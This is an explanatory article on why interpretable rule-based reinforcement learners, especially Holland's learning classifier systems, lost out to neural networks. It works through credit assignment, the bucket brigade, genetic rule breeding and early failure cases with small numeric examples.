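# Why interpretable rule-based reinforcement learners lost out to neural networks

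## What is a rule-based reinforcement learner?

A rule-based reinforcement learner is a computer program that learns by trial and error and stores its behaviour as if-then rules or in a similarly readable form, such as a decision tree, a set of logic clauses or a short program. John Holland, the American computer scientist best known for the genetic algorithm, proposed the first such design in 1976, and he and Judith Reitman had a working version two years later. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes its first test, a maze with seven locations and two possible actions. Researchers built many variations over the following decades, but neural networks, which store what they learn as large collections of numbers, then displaced nearly all of them.

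That history raises the questions of why the rule-based learners lost and whether their readability helped with safety. It would have helped if someone reading the rules could foresee or prevent bad behaviour that testing alone would have missed. Answering both questions requires some basic reinforcement learning and a definition of "readable", which is harder to define than it looks.

### Learning from reward

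In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards rather than by being shown the right answers. The agent observes the current state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the aim as finding a policy that maximises the total reward over time.

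A simple example is a delivery robot with three sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. The first reads 1 when the left corridor is clear, the second when a ceiling lamp is on, and the third when the battery is low. At every junction the robot can go left, towards the charger, or right, towards the delivery point. It earns a reward of 1 for docking with a low battery or for delivering a parcel, and 0 for everything else. A sensible policy is to go left when the corridor is clear and the battery is low, and right otherwise. The robot has to learn that the lamp doesn't affect the reward.

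Rewards often arrive late, so the agent needs a way to compare a reward now with one later. The usual device is a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The discounted total, or return, is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts for 0.81. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A value function predicts this return, either for a state or for a particular action in a state. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value because it leads to later rewards.

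Suppose now that the charger is two junctions away. The sensors read 111 at the first junction, where the lamp is on, and 101 at the second, where it is off. The robot goes left both times and docks. It gets a reward only after the second turn, though the first was just as necessary. The credit-assignment problem is working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a later reward. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on AI alignment), calls artificial intelligence in general "basically credit assignment" and takes Holland's work as an early example.

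One standard solution is Q-learning. After each step the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a), the value of action *a* in state *s*, part of the way towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The number α sets how far the estimate moves. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the first successful run raises the estimate for going left at 101 to 0.5. The estimate for going left at 111 stays at 0, because the next junction had no value yet when the robot got there. On the second run that junction has a value of 0.5, so the estimate at 111 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Credit moves backwards in this way over repeated runs, until the estimates settle at 1 for the second junction and 0.9 for the first. Holland's own scheme, the bucket brigade, also moves credit back one step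 at a time, with each active rule passing credit to the rules active just before it.

Three sensors give only eight readings, so the robot could keep a table with a row for each. But every extra sensor doubles the size of the table. Twenty sensors give about a million readings, and a hundred give about 10³⁰, nearly all of which the robot will never meet. It therefore has to generalise, which means using its experience in other states to act sensibly in a new one. How it generalises depends on how it stores what it has learned.

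### Rules and weights

Holland wrote the condition of a rule with three symbols. A 0 or a 1 demands that value from the sensor in that position, and a # accepts either value. The rule "1#1 → left" therefore applies to the readings 101 and 111. In words: if the left corridor is clear and the battery is low, go left, whatever the lamp is doing. Two more rules, "0## → right" and "##0 → right", complete the robot's policy. (Researchers in this field call a single rule of this kind a "classifier", which can confuse anyone who knows the word as a name for programs that sort data into classes.)

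The # makes a rule general. With twenty sensors, a rule that fixes two of them and leaves the other eighteen as # covers 262,144 readings. But a rule is overgeneral if it is right in only some of the situations it covers. For example, "1## → left" sends the robot to the charger even when its battery is full. Good rules are also hard to find, because twenty sensors allow 3²⁰ different conditions, about 3.5 billion.

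A neural network stores its behaviour as weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. For the robot a single weighted sum is enough. Call the sensor readings s₁, s₂ and s₃, and go left whenever

0.8s₁ − 0.1s₂ + 0.9s₃ − 1.3 > 0

| Sensors | Matching rules | Weighted sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0## and ##0 | −1.3 | right |
| 001 | 0## | −0.4 | right |
| 010 | 0## and ##0 | −1.4 | right |
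| 011 | 0## | −0.5 | right |
| 100 | ##0 | −0.5 | right |
| 101 | 1#1 | 0.4 | left |
| 110 | ##0 | −0.6 | right |
| 111 | 1#1 | 0.3 | left |

The rules and the sum produce the same behaviour in all eight cases, but the rules are easier to check and edit. They leave out the lamp, whereas the sum gives it a small negative weight, as training tends to do, so a reader has to check the cases to be sure that the lamp never changes a decision. An engineer who deletes "1#1 → left" knows exactly which two readings now lack a rule. Changing the weight on the battery sensor shifts the sum for all four readings with a low battery, and may change the action in only some of them. These shared weights are useful during learning, because one experience improves the estimates for many states at once and nobody has to find the right condition first.

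Practical networks stack many such sums in layers, with a nonlinear step after each layer, because a single sum cannot express a policy like "go left when exactly one of the two outer sensors reads 1". Two rules, "1#0 → left" and "0#1 → left", cover those cases.

### The families

Holland's classifier systems keep a population of rules like "1#1 → left" and score each one by reward. They produce new rules with a genetic algorithm, which copies, recombines and mutates the better rules and discards the worse ones. Fuzzy rules have conditions that can be partly true. A battery at 30 per cent might count as "low" to degree 0.6, and the rule then has a correspondingly weaker influence on the action. Logic rules refer to objects and the relations between them, so one rule, such as "head for a charger if nothing stands between it and the robot", works for any number of chargers. Decision trees test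 one condition at a time, and every path ends in an action. Programmatic policies are short programs that can also use arithmetic and whatever else the programming language allows.

Researchers still work on all of these. Among more than 250 papers, Saulières lists 54 that learn an understandable policy directly. Of those 54, 12 use rules, 10 use decision trees and 3 use programs. Most of the others use hierarchies of simpler policies, graphs or equations.

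The line between rules and weights is also less clear than the robot example suggests. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a short program that chooses among standard heuristics for deciding which job to process next. One branch, which gives priority to the job with the most work remaining, looks like an ordinary if-then rule, but its condition is a weighted sum of five features, like the sum an artificial neuron computes. The weights include 1.20 on the availability of operations and −1.84 on the variation in their processing times.

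### What counts as readable

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. The strictest meaning he discussed was simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that this could refer to either the work involved in a single decision or the size of the whole model, and that the two can differ greatly in a decision tree.

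A single decision can be easy to follow even when the whole decision tree is too long to read. If the robot has twenty sensors and a full tree checks every one of them, a person can follow one decision by answering twenty yes-or-no questions, which takes twenty seconds at one second each. But the tree has over a million endpoints and about as many questions, so reading all of it at the same pace would take about twelve days without sleep. A small neural network with twenty inputs, eight units in its middle layer and one output has only 177 numbers. Working out one of its decisions by hand takes far longer than with the tree, but the whole network fits on a page, though a reader might not be able to make sense of it.

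Lipton denied that rules, trees or linear models are interpretable by nature, and held that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that simple rules do not help much when there are so many that nobody can work out the decision in their head. The distinction still matters in practice, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), where the researchers had to limit the depth of their standard decision trees to count them as simulatable.

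Lipton wrote mainly about models that learn from labelled examples and left reinforcement learning aside. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) applied the two senses to reinforcement learning in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks, a procedure known as distillation. To compare readability, they rewrote policies as plain step-by-step code, then measured how long each took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. These measurements stand in for a human reader's effort and cost much less than studies with human readers. Trees chose actions faster than networks on simple control tasks. Networks could, however, occupy fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters.

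One of their examples also shows how much a reader still has to work out after following a policy's calculation. In "mountain car", a standard exercise, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policy uses nine numbers to compute three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each action, and the car takes the action with the largest sum. For a car at rest near the valley floor, at position −0.5, the sums are about 0.09 for pushing left, −0.53 for coasting and 0.44 for pushing right, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left at a speed of 0.01 at the same position, the sums are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Around that point, the policy roughly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This pattern isn't written in the code, so a reader has to try some cases to notice it, and would need to know something about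 the valley to see why it works. Kohler and colleagues add that a person might have to read a policy many times before a run ends, which could be a key difference between reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples.

A reader must also know what the inputs mean. To understand the rule "1#1 → left", for example, a reader must know that the third digit stands for the battery. Lipton calls a model decomposable when each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed.

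The policies discussed here are interpretable by design, or "intrinsically" interpretable, meaning that people can read them directly. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training for a policy that may itself be opaque. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to explain the first model's strategy in words. Its developers trained the second model to match explanations given by human players, so its explanations could sound plausible without accurately describing why the agent acted.

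Distillation can fall on either side of this line. Saulières lists 34 papers that build a readable imitation of an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees. If the tree then replaces the network, its readers see the policy that chooses the actions. If the network stays in control, the tree only describes it, and will mislead readers wherever the imitation fails.

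## How did Holland's classifier systems learn?

The rules in Holland's classifier systems chose the actions directly, so nobody needed a second model to explain them. But Holland used rules because he wanted a general theory of how animals, markets and other systems adapt to changing surroundings. In a survey of his work, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) report his view that adaptation never reaches a final best state, and that a system in stable equilibrium is "essentially dead". Most researchers in the fields he drew on, such as economics and control theory, were looking for equilibria.

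Holland also had a practical objection to expert systems, the best-known AI programs of the time. Developers wrote the rules for these programs by hand after questioning specialists. An expert system could do well on the cases its developers had foreseen and fail badly on cases just outside those, a weakness Holland called brittleness. His remedy was to keep the if-then rules but have the program write, score and replace them itself for as long as it ran.

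According to Forrest and Mitchell, if-then rules were a natural choice because they were popular in artificial intelligence. They also resembled the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a cell assembly, a group of neurons that fires when a particular event occurs. Kenneth De Jong, a computer scientist who worked on a rival design, described another advantage in a paper in the conference volume *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (edited by Grefenstette, 1987). If a genetic algorithm recombines two programs in an ordinary language such as Pascal, the result will seldom even run, because the meaning of each line depends on the lines around it. An unordered set of rules doesn't have this problem. De Jong was interested in separate rules because a genetic algorithm can alter them one at a time, though the same separateness also lets a person read them one at a time.

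### CS-1 and its two mazes

Holland and Reitman called their 1978 program CS-1, for Cognitive System Level 1. As Bull describes it, a rule could apply at a given step only if its condition matched the current sensor readings, the program's last action and a short-term memory called the message list. Each rule also specified an action and a message, a string of 0s and 1s that the rule could add to the list to influence later choices. All the rules were random at first.

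CS-1 kept a few numbers for every rule, including its age, how often it had been used, and a prediction of the reward that typically followed. To choose an action, the program collected the matching rules and ranked them by factors including predicted reward and how specifically they matched. It then picked one of the top ten by chance and halved that rule's age.

CS-1 also kept a list of every rule that had acted since the last reward. When a new reward came, it revised the predictions of all the rules on the list, sharply cutting those higher than the reward and keeping or raising the rest. It also adjusted each rule's credit by comparing the rule's prediction with that of the next rule to act. Bull considers this an early form of temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

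After every ten rewards, the genetic algorithm bred a new rule from two existing ones, favouring parents with high predicted rewards, and deleted an old rule to make room. Together these procedures pushed CS-1 towards rules that were general but not too general. A very specific rule rarely matched anything, so it aged quickly and was likely to be deleted. An overgeneral rule applied in situations with both good and bad outcomes, so it often predicted too much reward. Its prediction then fell, which made it less likely to become a parent.

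In the seven-location maze, CS-1 always started in the middle and had to keep going in one direction until it reached the reward at the end. An internal value determined whether left or right was correct. Two rules, one for each direction, are enough to solve this maze, but the genetic algorithm tended to fill the population with copies of a single very general rule. Bull thinks this is why Holland and Reitman ran the algorithm separately on the rules for left and right. CS-1 solved the maze, but its design was closely fitted to that task.

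Holland and Reitman then moved the trained program to a larger maze, where it learned faster than a fresh copy starting from random rules. This was a small example of the continual adaptation Holland wanted, with old rules serving as raw material for a new problem. However, Bull's analysis of the inputs indicates that good general rules for the small maze needed only minor changes to work in the large one. In 1981, Stewart Wilson, who later became the most influential designer of classifier systems after Holland, used a program based on CS-1 to centre a camera on its target. The images were real, but separate image-processing software first had to turn them into strings of 0s and 1s.

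### One cycle of the standard architecture

Holland published a revised design in 1980, and it remained the standard one for many years. It replaced CS-1's several scores with a single number for each rule, its strength. One cycle goes like this:

1. The system posts the sensor readings on the message list.
2. It compares every rule with the messages on the list and collects the rules that match.
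3. It calculates a bid for each matching rule.
4. It holds a lottery in which a rule's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. The outcome determines the action and which rules post messages for the next cycle.
5. It subtracts each winner's bid from its strength and shares the proceeds equally among the winners of the previous cycle. Any reward from the environment goes to the rule that produced the last action.
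6. Every so often, the genetic algorithm replaces some weak rules with new ones bred from strong rules.

The bid in step 3 is

Bid = β × specificity × strength

Specificity is the fraction of a rule's condition that is not #, and β (beta) is a small constant that scales how much of its strength a rule bids. Suppose the delivery robot reads 101 and two of its rules match. The rule "1#1 → left" has a specificity of 2/3, and "1## → right" has one of 1/3. If both have a strength of 150 and β is 0.1, they bid 10 and 5, so the robot goes left two times out of three. Someone who reads these two rules without their strengths can see that they conflict but can't tell which usually wins.

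The lottery is needed because a system that always followed the highest bid would never test whether a weaker rule was better. *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008) contrasts the lottery with ordinary auctions, in which the highest bidder wins. Holland studied the same trade-off using an imaginary two-armed slot machine with unknown odds. He argued that the number of pulls given to the arm that looks better should grow slightly faster than exponentially relative to the number given to the other, but that the player should never entirely abandon the other arm.

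Holland also changed what a rule's score measured. CS-1 favored rules that predicted the reward accurately, while the standard design favors rules that bring in a lot of credit on average. In the standard design, a rule that earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise can end up about as strong as one that reliably earns 50. Bull suggests that, with hindsight, this change was perhaps the most important difference between the two systems.

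### How the bucket brigade moves credit

Holland called the payments in step 5 the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

Smith describes the scheme as a market in messages. A rule buys a message with its bid, then posts its own message and profits if that sells for more than it paid. The environment sells the sensor readings and buys useful actions, so all the money ultimately comes from there. This differs slightly from the equal shares in step 5, because in a true market only the rule that supplied the message would be paid. The two versions are equivalent when a single rule wins each cycle.

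Suppose three rules, A, B and C, always act in that order, and C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule is fully specific (specificity 1) and starts with a strength of 100. With β = 0.1, each rule bids a tenth of its strength.

On the first pass, A pays 10 to the environment for the sensor reading. B then pays 10 to A, and C pays 10 to B. A and B have each paid 10 and received 10, so they are back at 100. C has paid 10 and received 50, which leaves it with 140.

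On the second pass, C bids 14 because its strength has risen to 140. B pays 10 and receives 14, which brings it to 104, and C finishes with 140 − 14 + 50 = 176. A still pays 10 and receives 10. On the third pass, B's higher strength raises its bid to 10.4, and A gains for the first time, by 0.4.

| After pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
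| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 20 | 229.2 | 343.3 | 451.4 |
| 50 | 455.3 | 486.5 | 497.9 |

The strengths stop changing when each rule pays out exactly what it takes in. For C, this happens when a tenth of its strength equals the reward:

β × strength = reward, so strength = reward/β = 50/0.1 = 500

B's strength stops changing when its bid equals C's, and A's stops when its bid equals B's, so both also end at 500. C reaches 450 after 20 passes, B after 35 and A after 49. In a chain of ten rules, the first would not gain anything until the tenth pass, and this slowness became a standard complaint about the method.

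The bucket brigade is appealing because it needs so little bookkeeping. CS-1 had to record every rule that had acted since the last reward, while the bucket brigade records only the winners of the previous cycle, however long the run. It also allows learning between rewards, because a rule can gain strength by leading to a strong successor. Forrest and Mitchell write that the bucket brigade and the genetic algorithm together anticipated many ideas in modern reinforcement learning. Holland himself credited Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which adjusted its estimate of a position based on the positions that followed.

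The resting strengths are odd in two ways. First, A ends up exactly as strong as C, although it acts two steps earlier. The scheme doesn't discount delayed rewards, so rules on a roundabout route to a reward can end up as strong as those on a direct one. Second, two rules with the same income can have very different strengths if one is more specific than the other. If half of C's condition consisted of #, C would bid only a twentieth of its strength, so its strength would have to reach 1,000 before its bid matched the reward of 50. The more general rule therefore gets more chances to be a parent.

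### Breeding new rules

The bucket brigade can only score rules that already exist. The system creates new ones with the genetic algorithm, which treats a rule's strength as its fitness. In Holland's patent, *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, the algorithm breeds from the strongest rules and replaces the weakest.

Suppose the robot hasn't yet found "1#1 → left", but has two overgeneral rules, "1## → left", which ignores the battery, and "##1 → left", which ignores the corridor. Each is right some of the time, so each earns some credit. The genetic algorithm lines up the two conditions, cuts both after the first symbol and swaps the ends, an operation called crossover:

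1 | ## and # | #1 become 1#1 and ###

One of the offspring is the correct rule. The other, "### → left", would send the robot to the charger in every situation. The genetic algorithm can't distinguish between them, so it adds both to the population, where the bucket brigade scores them. It also occasionally changes a symbol at random. This is called mutation, and unlike crossover alone, it can bring back a symbol that has disappeared from the whole population.

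Holland theorized that useful fragments, or "building blocks", spread through a population in this way. Every trial of "1#1" also indirectly tests all the patterns it contains, such as a 1 in first place. The system keeps no statistics on these fragments, but if rules that contain a fragment tend to do well, they have more offspring, and the fragment becomes more common. Holland called this "implicit parallelism", because testing a modest number of rules samples a much larger number of fragments. Forrest and Mitchell report that researchers still disagree about how far experiments or mathematics can show that adaptive systems work on these principles.

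A classifier system applies the genetic algorithm to single rules, and the whole population makes up the policy. De Jong and his students at the University of Pittsburgh instead made each member of the population a complete set of rules, and used the genetic algorithm to breed whole sets with one another. This largely avoids the credit-assignment problem, because each set is scored as a whole, but the learner has to try many complete policies, including bad ones. In 1987, De Jong reported the prevailing opinion that Holland's version would suit systems that learn while in use and can't be allowed sudden, radical changes in behaviour, while the Pittsburgh version would suit learning offline. He added that there was too little experience with either to be sure.

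The genetic algorithm plays a fairly minor part in classifier systems, which surprised people who knew Holland for inventing it. One explanation is that Holland was trying to build a model of cognition, not the best possible search method.

### Exceptions and chains

As a model of cognition, a classifier system needed more than a set of individually good rules. Holland expected the rules to organise themselves and was particularly interested in default hierarchies, in which a general rule covers the usual case and more specific rules cover the exceptions. A learner might start with broad categories like "moving object" and "stationary object", and later split off narrower ones, such as "insect", that call for a different response.

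Default hierarchies can save many rules. For example, a robot with twenty sensors might have to turn right whenever the first sensor reads 1, unless all twenty do, in which case it should turn left. A default hierarchy needs only two rules for this: a 1 followed by nineteen #s for turning right, and twenty 1s for turning left. If rules could not override one another, the robot would need nineteen rules for turning right, each requiring a 0 from a different one of the other sensors, plus the rule for turning left.

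The bidding formula lets the exception override the default. When all the sensors read 1, both rules match. The default has a specificity of 1/20 and the exception 1, so at equal strength the exception bids twenty times as much and wins about 95 per cent of the time. In every other case the exception doesn't match, so it can't interfere with the default. (A rule made up entirely of #s would always bid zero, so even the broadest default needs some condition.) The exception's advantage shifts as the bucket brigade adjusts the strengths of the two rules.

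Holland expected competition to also protect what the system had already learned. In a familiar situation, strong old rules would outbid new ones, which would, in his words, "wait gracefully in the wings as hypotheses about what to do" when something unfamiliar came up. The protection is incomplete, however, because a weak rule that matches will sometimes win the lottery.

The other kind of organisation was the chain, in which one rule's message triggers the next rule. Holland proposed that rules could form chains using tags, parts of a message that serve as an address. If every message begins with a two-digit tag, 00 for sensor readings and 01 for messages from one rule to another, the robot's reading of 111 appears on the list as 00111. One rule has the condition 001#1 and the message 01###. In a rule's message, # means "copy this digit from whatever matched", so the rule posts 01111. On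 the next cycle, a rule with the condition 01#1# can match that message and so respond to the lamp having been on a moment ago, even if it is now off.

Chains like this could in principle let a classifier system remember things, carry out plans of several steps and combine its sensor readings with its own earlier conclusions. But they also meant that a reader couldn't understand a condition such as 01#1# without finding the rules that post messages tagged 01. Bull notes that, with an occasional exception, modern classifier systems have neither tags nor default hierarchies of this kind.

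### The early demonstrations

The best-known engineering example dates from 1983, when David Goldberg, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, connected a classifier system to a computer simulation of a natural-gas pipeline. Starting from random rules, the system learned to operate the pipeline in normal summer and winter conditions and to raise an alarm when there was a leak. Leak detection suits a default hierarchy because the answer is nearly always "no leak", and only certain combinations of readings require a different one. The result showed that the standard design could learn a control task that engineers cared about, though only in simulation.

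Wilson's ANIMAT, from 1985, was a simulated animal on a grid. It could sense the eight squares around it and move to any clear one, and it earned a reward for finding food. Bull reports that it learned effective paths to the food. Wilson had simplified Holland's design considerably. He removed the message list, so ANIMAT had no memory and no chains of messages, and he had the bucket brigade credit all the matching rules that recommended the chosen action as a group.

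Wilson also encountered the problem of the missing discount. He observed that the system had "nothing which preferentially reinforces the most expeditious classifiers", so nothing made it favor short paths over long ones. He had each rule keep an estimate of how many steps remained until the food, and divided the rule's strength by that estimate when the system chose an action. Two rules with a strength of 500, estimated to be two and five steps from the food, would count as 250 and 100. Wilson replaced this workaround with an ordinary discount factor in a later system.

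In 1988, George Robertson and Rick Riolo tested something closer to Holland's full design, with the message list in place. Their task was to predict the next letter in a sequence. In a repeating sequence like ABCABC, the current letter determines the next one, so each prediction needs only one rule. In ABACABAC, an A may lead to either B or C, so the system has to remember the letter before the A, and to do this one rule has to leave a message for another. Robertson ran his version on the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that could compare many rules with the messages at once, which allowed much larger populations of rules. Robertson and Riolo found that classifier systems worked well on tasks of moderate size but failed on larger ones.

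## Why were the first classifier systems unreliable?

Robertson and Riolo's trouble with larger tasks was typical of the period. *Learning classifier systems* (2007), a conference tutorial, attributes a sharp fall in interest in the late 1980s and early 1990s to complex interactions between the systems' learning mechanisms. Bull likewise writes that researchers struggled to get the behaviour Holland had envisaged, despite many modifications. Neural networks did not dominate reinforcement learning until the mid-2010s, so they probably did not cause this first decline. The main problems were how classifier systems assigned credit and how the genetic algorithm then used the results.

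### Weak credit for early rules

The bucket brigade is slow to reward the early rules in a chain, and the first credit to reach them is tiny. If the chain of A, B and C were extended to ten rules, the first rule would gain nothing until the tenth pass, and then only 0.00000004, because each rule passes back just a tenth of what it gains. Smith found the same "extreme attenuation" in a mathematical model of the bucket brigade.

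With enough repetition, all ten rules should still end up equally strong. But in a 1989 critical review of the field, Wilson and Goldberg reported that the earlier rules tended to stay weaker however often the system repeated the sequence. They therefore called bucket-brigade chains "quite fragile", in a passage quoted in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995).

They gave two reasons. The first is that the lottery can hand any step to a different rule, so a run that starts far from the reward has more chances to go wrong. Suppose the right rule wins each step 90 per cent of the time, and that when it loses, the rule that wins instead pays almost nothing. Each rule then earns on average 90 per cent of what its successor bids. Counting back from the end of the chain, the strengths settle at 500, 450, 405 and so on, down to about 194 for the first of ten rules. In a real system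 the gap could grow further, because a weaker rule bids less and so loses the lottery more often. The second reason is that many routes lead into the same last few steps, so the rules for those steps receive credit more often.

### Payment without contribution

Holland's scheme also strengthened rules that contributed nothing. The winners of one cycle split the next cycle's winning bids equally, whether or not their messages were useful. Suppose two fully specific rules win together. One posts the message that triggers the next rule, and the other posts a message about the lamp that no rule reads. If the next rule bids 20, each receives 10. Both settle at a strength of 100, so the useless rule is rated as highly as the useful one, which would have reached 200 on its own.

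Paying only the rule that supplied the message would prevent this. But a rule can collect undeserved payments even when only one rule acts at a time, as Grefenstette's *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988) showed with a small example. The example resembles the end of a board game with two starting positions, where a big win is worth 1,000, a narrow win 300 and a loss nothing. The first position always leads to the big win. In the second, the program must choose between a rule that leads to the narrow win and a decoy rule that leads to a loss. The same rule makes the last move before both the big win and the loss. The big wins keep that rule strong, so it pays the decoy well whenever the decoy acts just before it.

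Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with a method he called profit sharing, a modified version of the scheme in CS-1. Profit sharing waits for the reward, then updates every rule that acted since the last one:

strength ← strength + b(reward − strength)

Here b is the fraction of its strength that a rule bids. A rule's strength therefore comes to predict the final reward. Under the bucket brigade, it predicts only the strength of the next rule. After 1,000 games without the genetic algorithm, the two methods gave these results:

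| | Bucket brigade | Profit sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the decoy | 644 | 4 |
| Strength of the rule leading to the narrow win | 300 | 300 |
| Strength of the shared last rule | 531 | 999 |
| Average reward (best possible: 650) | 526 | 628 |

With the final strengths that the bucket brigade assigns, the decoy is chosen in the lottery about two times in three. Profit sharing nearly eliminates the decoy, so the shared last rule acts almost only where it earns a reward.

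Grefenstette also ran both methods, this time with the genetic algorithm, on a task with 288 states and eight decisions before each reward. The best possible average reward was 1,000. Random moves averaged 250, the bucket brigade 468, and profit sharing 632. He cautioned that the results depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune, but the scores fit the earlier trouble with chains of about this length.

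Profit sharing also has drawbacks. Like CS-1, it needs a record of every rule that acted, and it treats each reward as the end of an episode. If a chess program receives a small reward for capturing a piece, the rules that acted before the capture get no credit for a later checkmate. The bucket brigade doesn't need episode boundaries, and it suits systems in which many rules act at once, as Holland intended.

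### Strong rules that are wrong

The shared last rule in Grefenstette's game is overgeneral because it makes the same move in two positions and is right in only one. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls strong overgeneral rules the "Achilles' heel" of systems that score rules by strength. Such rules arise when a correct action earns more in some situations than in others.

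For example, suppose the delivery robot now earns 10 for a delivery and only 3 for docking, each decision earns its reward immediately, and the left corridor is always clear. The battery is low half the time. The rule "1#1 → left" applies only when the battery is low, and always earns 3. The overgeneral rule "1## → right" earns 10 when the battery is full and nothing when it is low.

The battery is full at three of every six junctions and low at the other three. Once the strengths settle, the overgeneral rule wins all three junctions with a full battery, where it has no competition, and two of the three with a low battery. It earns 30 from these five wins, an average of 6, so it bids 6, while the correct rule bids 3. The robot therefore drives away from the charger two-thirds of the time when its battery is low, and further learning doesn't correct this.

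A designer could reduce the problem by raising the reward for docking. But in tasks with delayed rewards, correct moves differ in value even if there is only one reward, because discounting makes a correct move far from the goal worth less than one next to it. Kovacs notes that all nontrivial sequential tasks have large differences of this kind.

### One score for acting and breeding

These errors do more damage because the genetic algorithm uses strength, the same number that guides the choice of actions, to decide which rules to copy and which to delete.

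In the robot example, the overgeneral rule has a strength of 180 and the correct rule has 45. The overgeneral rule bids a smaller fraction of its strength because it is less specific. With these strengths, it is four times as likely to become a parent, and the correct rule is four times as likely to be deleted. In a mathematical model that Bull and Kovacs describe in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, a wrong rule with a higher average reward could drive a correct one extinct, unless rules that applied together had to share their rewards.

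The genetic algorithm also tends to delete early rules in a chain, because it removes weak rules as useless and these are weak only because they are far from the reward. Deleting one stops the rule before it from receiving strength, so that rule weakens and is likely to be deleted too. Meanwhile, free-riding rules are strong enough to be selected for reproduction.

A genetic algorithm normally searches for one best solution, but a classifier system needs many different rules that together cover the task. Bull and Kovacs describe a 1989 study in which Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendón modelled this conflict with only 18 possible rules and three simple tasks. A standard genetic algorithm failed to keep a complete set of rules because it favoured the rules that received the most reward. Making similar rules share their rewards solved two of the tasks, but failed on the third because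 crossing two useful rules always produced useless ones. Preventing dissimilar rules from being crossed helped with that task but broke the solution to another.

Even a system that had settled on a good set of rules could lose it, because the genetic algorithm kept adding new ones. Bull and Kovacs cite two studies from the early 1990s that found this disrupted good rule sets, at least temporarily. They also report that default hierarchies were hard to form and keep, and that researchers had largely lost interest in them by the early 1990s.

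Grefenstette tried using separate scores for these jobs. His program RUDI chose actions by profit-sharing strength. It used bucket-brigade strength only to identify rules that tended to act in sequence, and placed those rules next to one another so that crossover would keep them together. It bred whole sets of rules, as the Pittsburgh systems did, and judged each set by its total reward. On the eight-decision task, RUDI earned 943 out of 1,000, compared with 724 for a version that bred whole sets without using either kind of strength. This supports the view that a single score was being used for too many jobs, though Grefenstette also gave up Holland's aim of breeding individual rules while the system was in use.

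### The corridor experiments

Wilson instead simplified his ANIMAT further, so that he could understand what remained, and published the result in 1994 as ZCS, a "zeroth-level" classifier system. Like ANIMAT, ZCS had no message list and credited the rules behind the chosen action as a group. It chose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the total strength of the matching rules behind each one, and ignored how specific those rules were. A discount factor of 0.71 reduced the credit at each step back from the reward. If no rule matched, or the matching rules were very weak, ZCS used a procedure called covering, which created a rule that matched the current sensor readings and gave it a random action.

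Dave Cliff and Susi Ross, at the University of Sussex, rebuilt ZCS and reproduced Wilson's results, in which a simulated animal learned to find food on a grid. They then added one or two bits of memory. The memory worked in small mazes where different squares looked identical, though they doubted it would scale. Every rule specified a move and a change to the memory, so two bits allowed 81 combinations and eight bits would allow 59,049, far too many for a population of 400 rules to cover.

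They also noticed that a system that had learned a maze well could suddenly start performing as badly as an untrained one. They suspected that the memory was the cause, so they built a winding corridor of 18 cells with food at one end. Every cell looked different, so the task needed no memory, and only one of the eight possible moves in each cell led towards the food. They expected the task to be easy, but even ZCS without memory could not learn it reliably.

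Cliff and Ross then varied the length of the corridor from 6 to 14 cells. They ran ZCS ten times on each length, with 10,000 trials per run, and started each trial in a random cell. With 6 cells, ZCS learned quickly and kept doing well. With 9, the average number of steps to the food spiked occasionally, and with 10, one spike came close to the level before learning. Beyond 11 cells, ZCS at its worst did worse than a random walk, and with 14 its performance was very rarely close to the best possible. Individual runs still found nearly perfect sets of rules, but then lost them. One run in the 13-cell corridor did worse than a random walk for about 500 trials in a row.

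Part of the explanation is the discount. In a 14-cell corridor, credit for the food passes back through 13 steps to reach the furthest cell:

0.71¹³ ≈ 0.0117, and 1 ÷ 0.0117 ≈ 85

Rules for the cell beside the food therefore receive about 85 times as much credit as rules for the furthest cell. They are also used more often, because every trial has to pass through the cell beside the food, while only one trial in 14 starts in the furthest cell.

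Because of this difference in credit, the genetic algorithm creates more rules for cells near the food than for distant ones. As a rough estimate, if each rule covered one cell and the 400 rules were divided in proportion to the credit available, the cell beside the food would have about 117 rules and the furthest cell one or two. Cliff and Ross counted the rules that matched each cell during a run and found them crowded near the food. They called this "greedy classifier creation".

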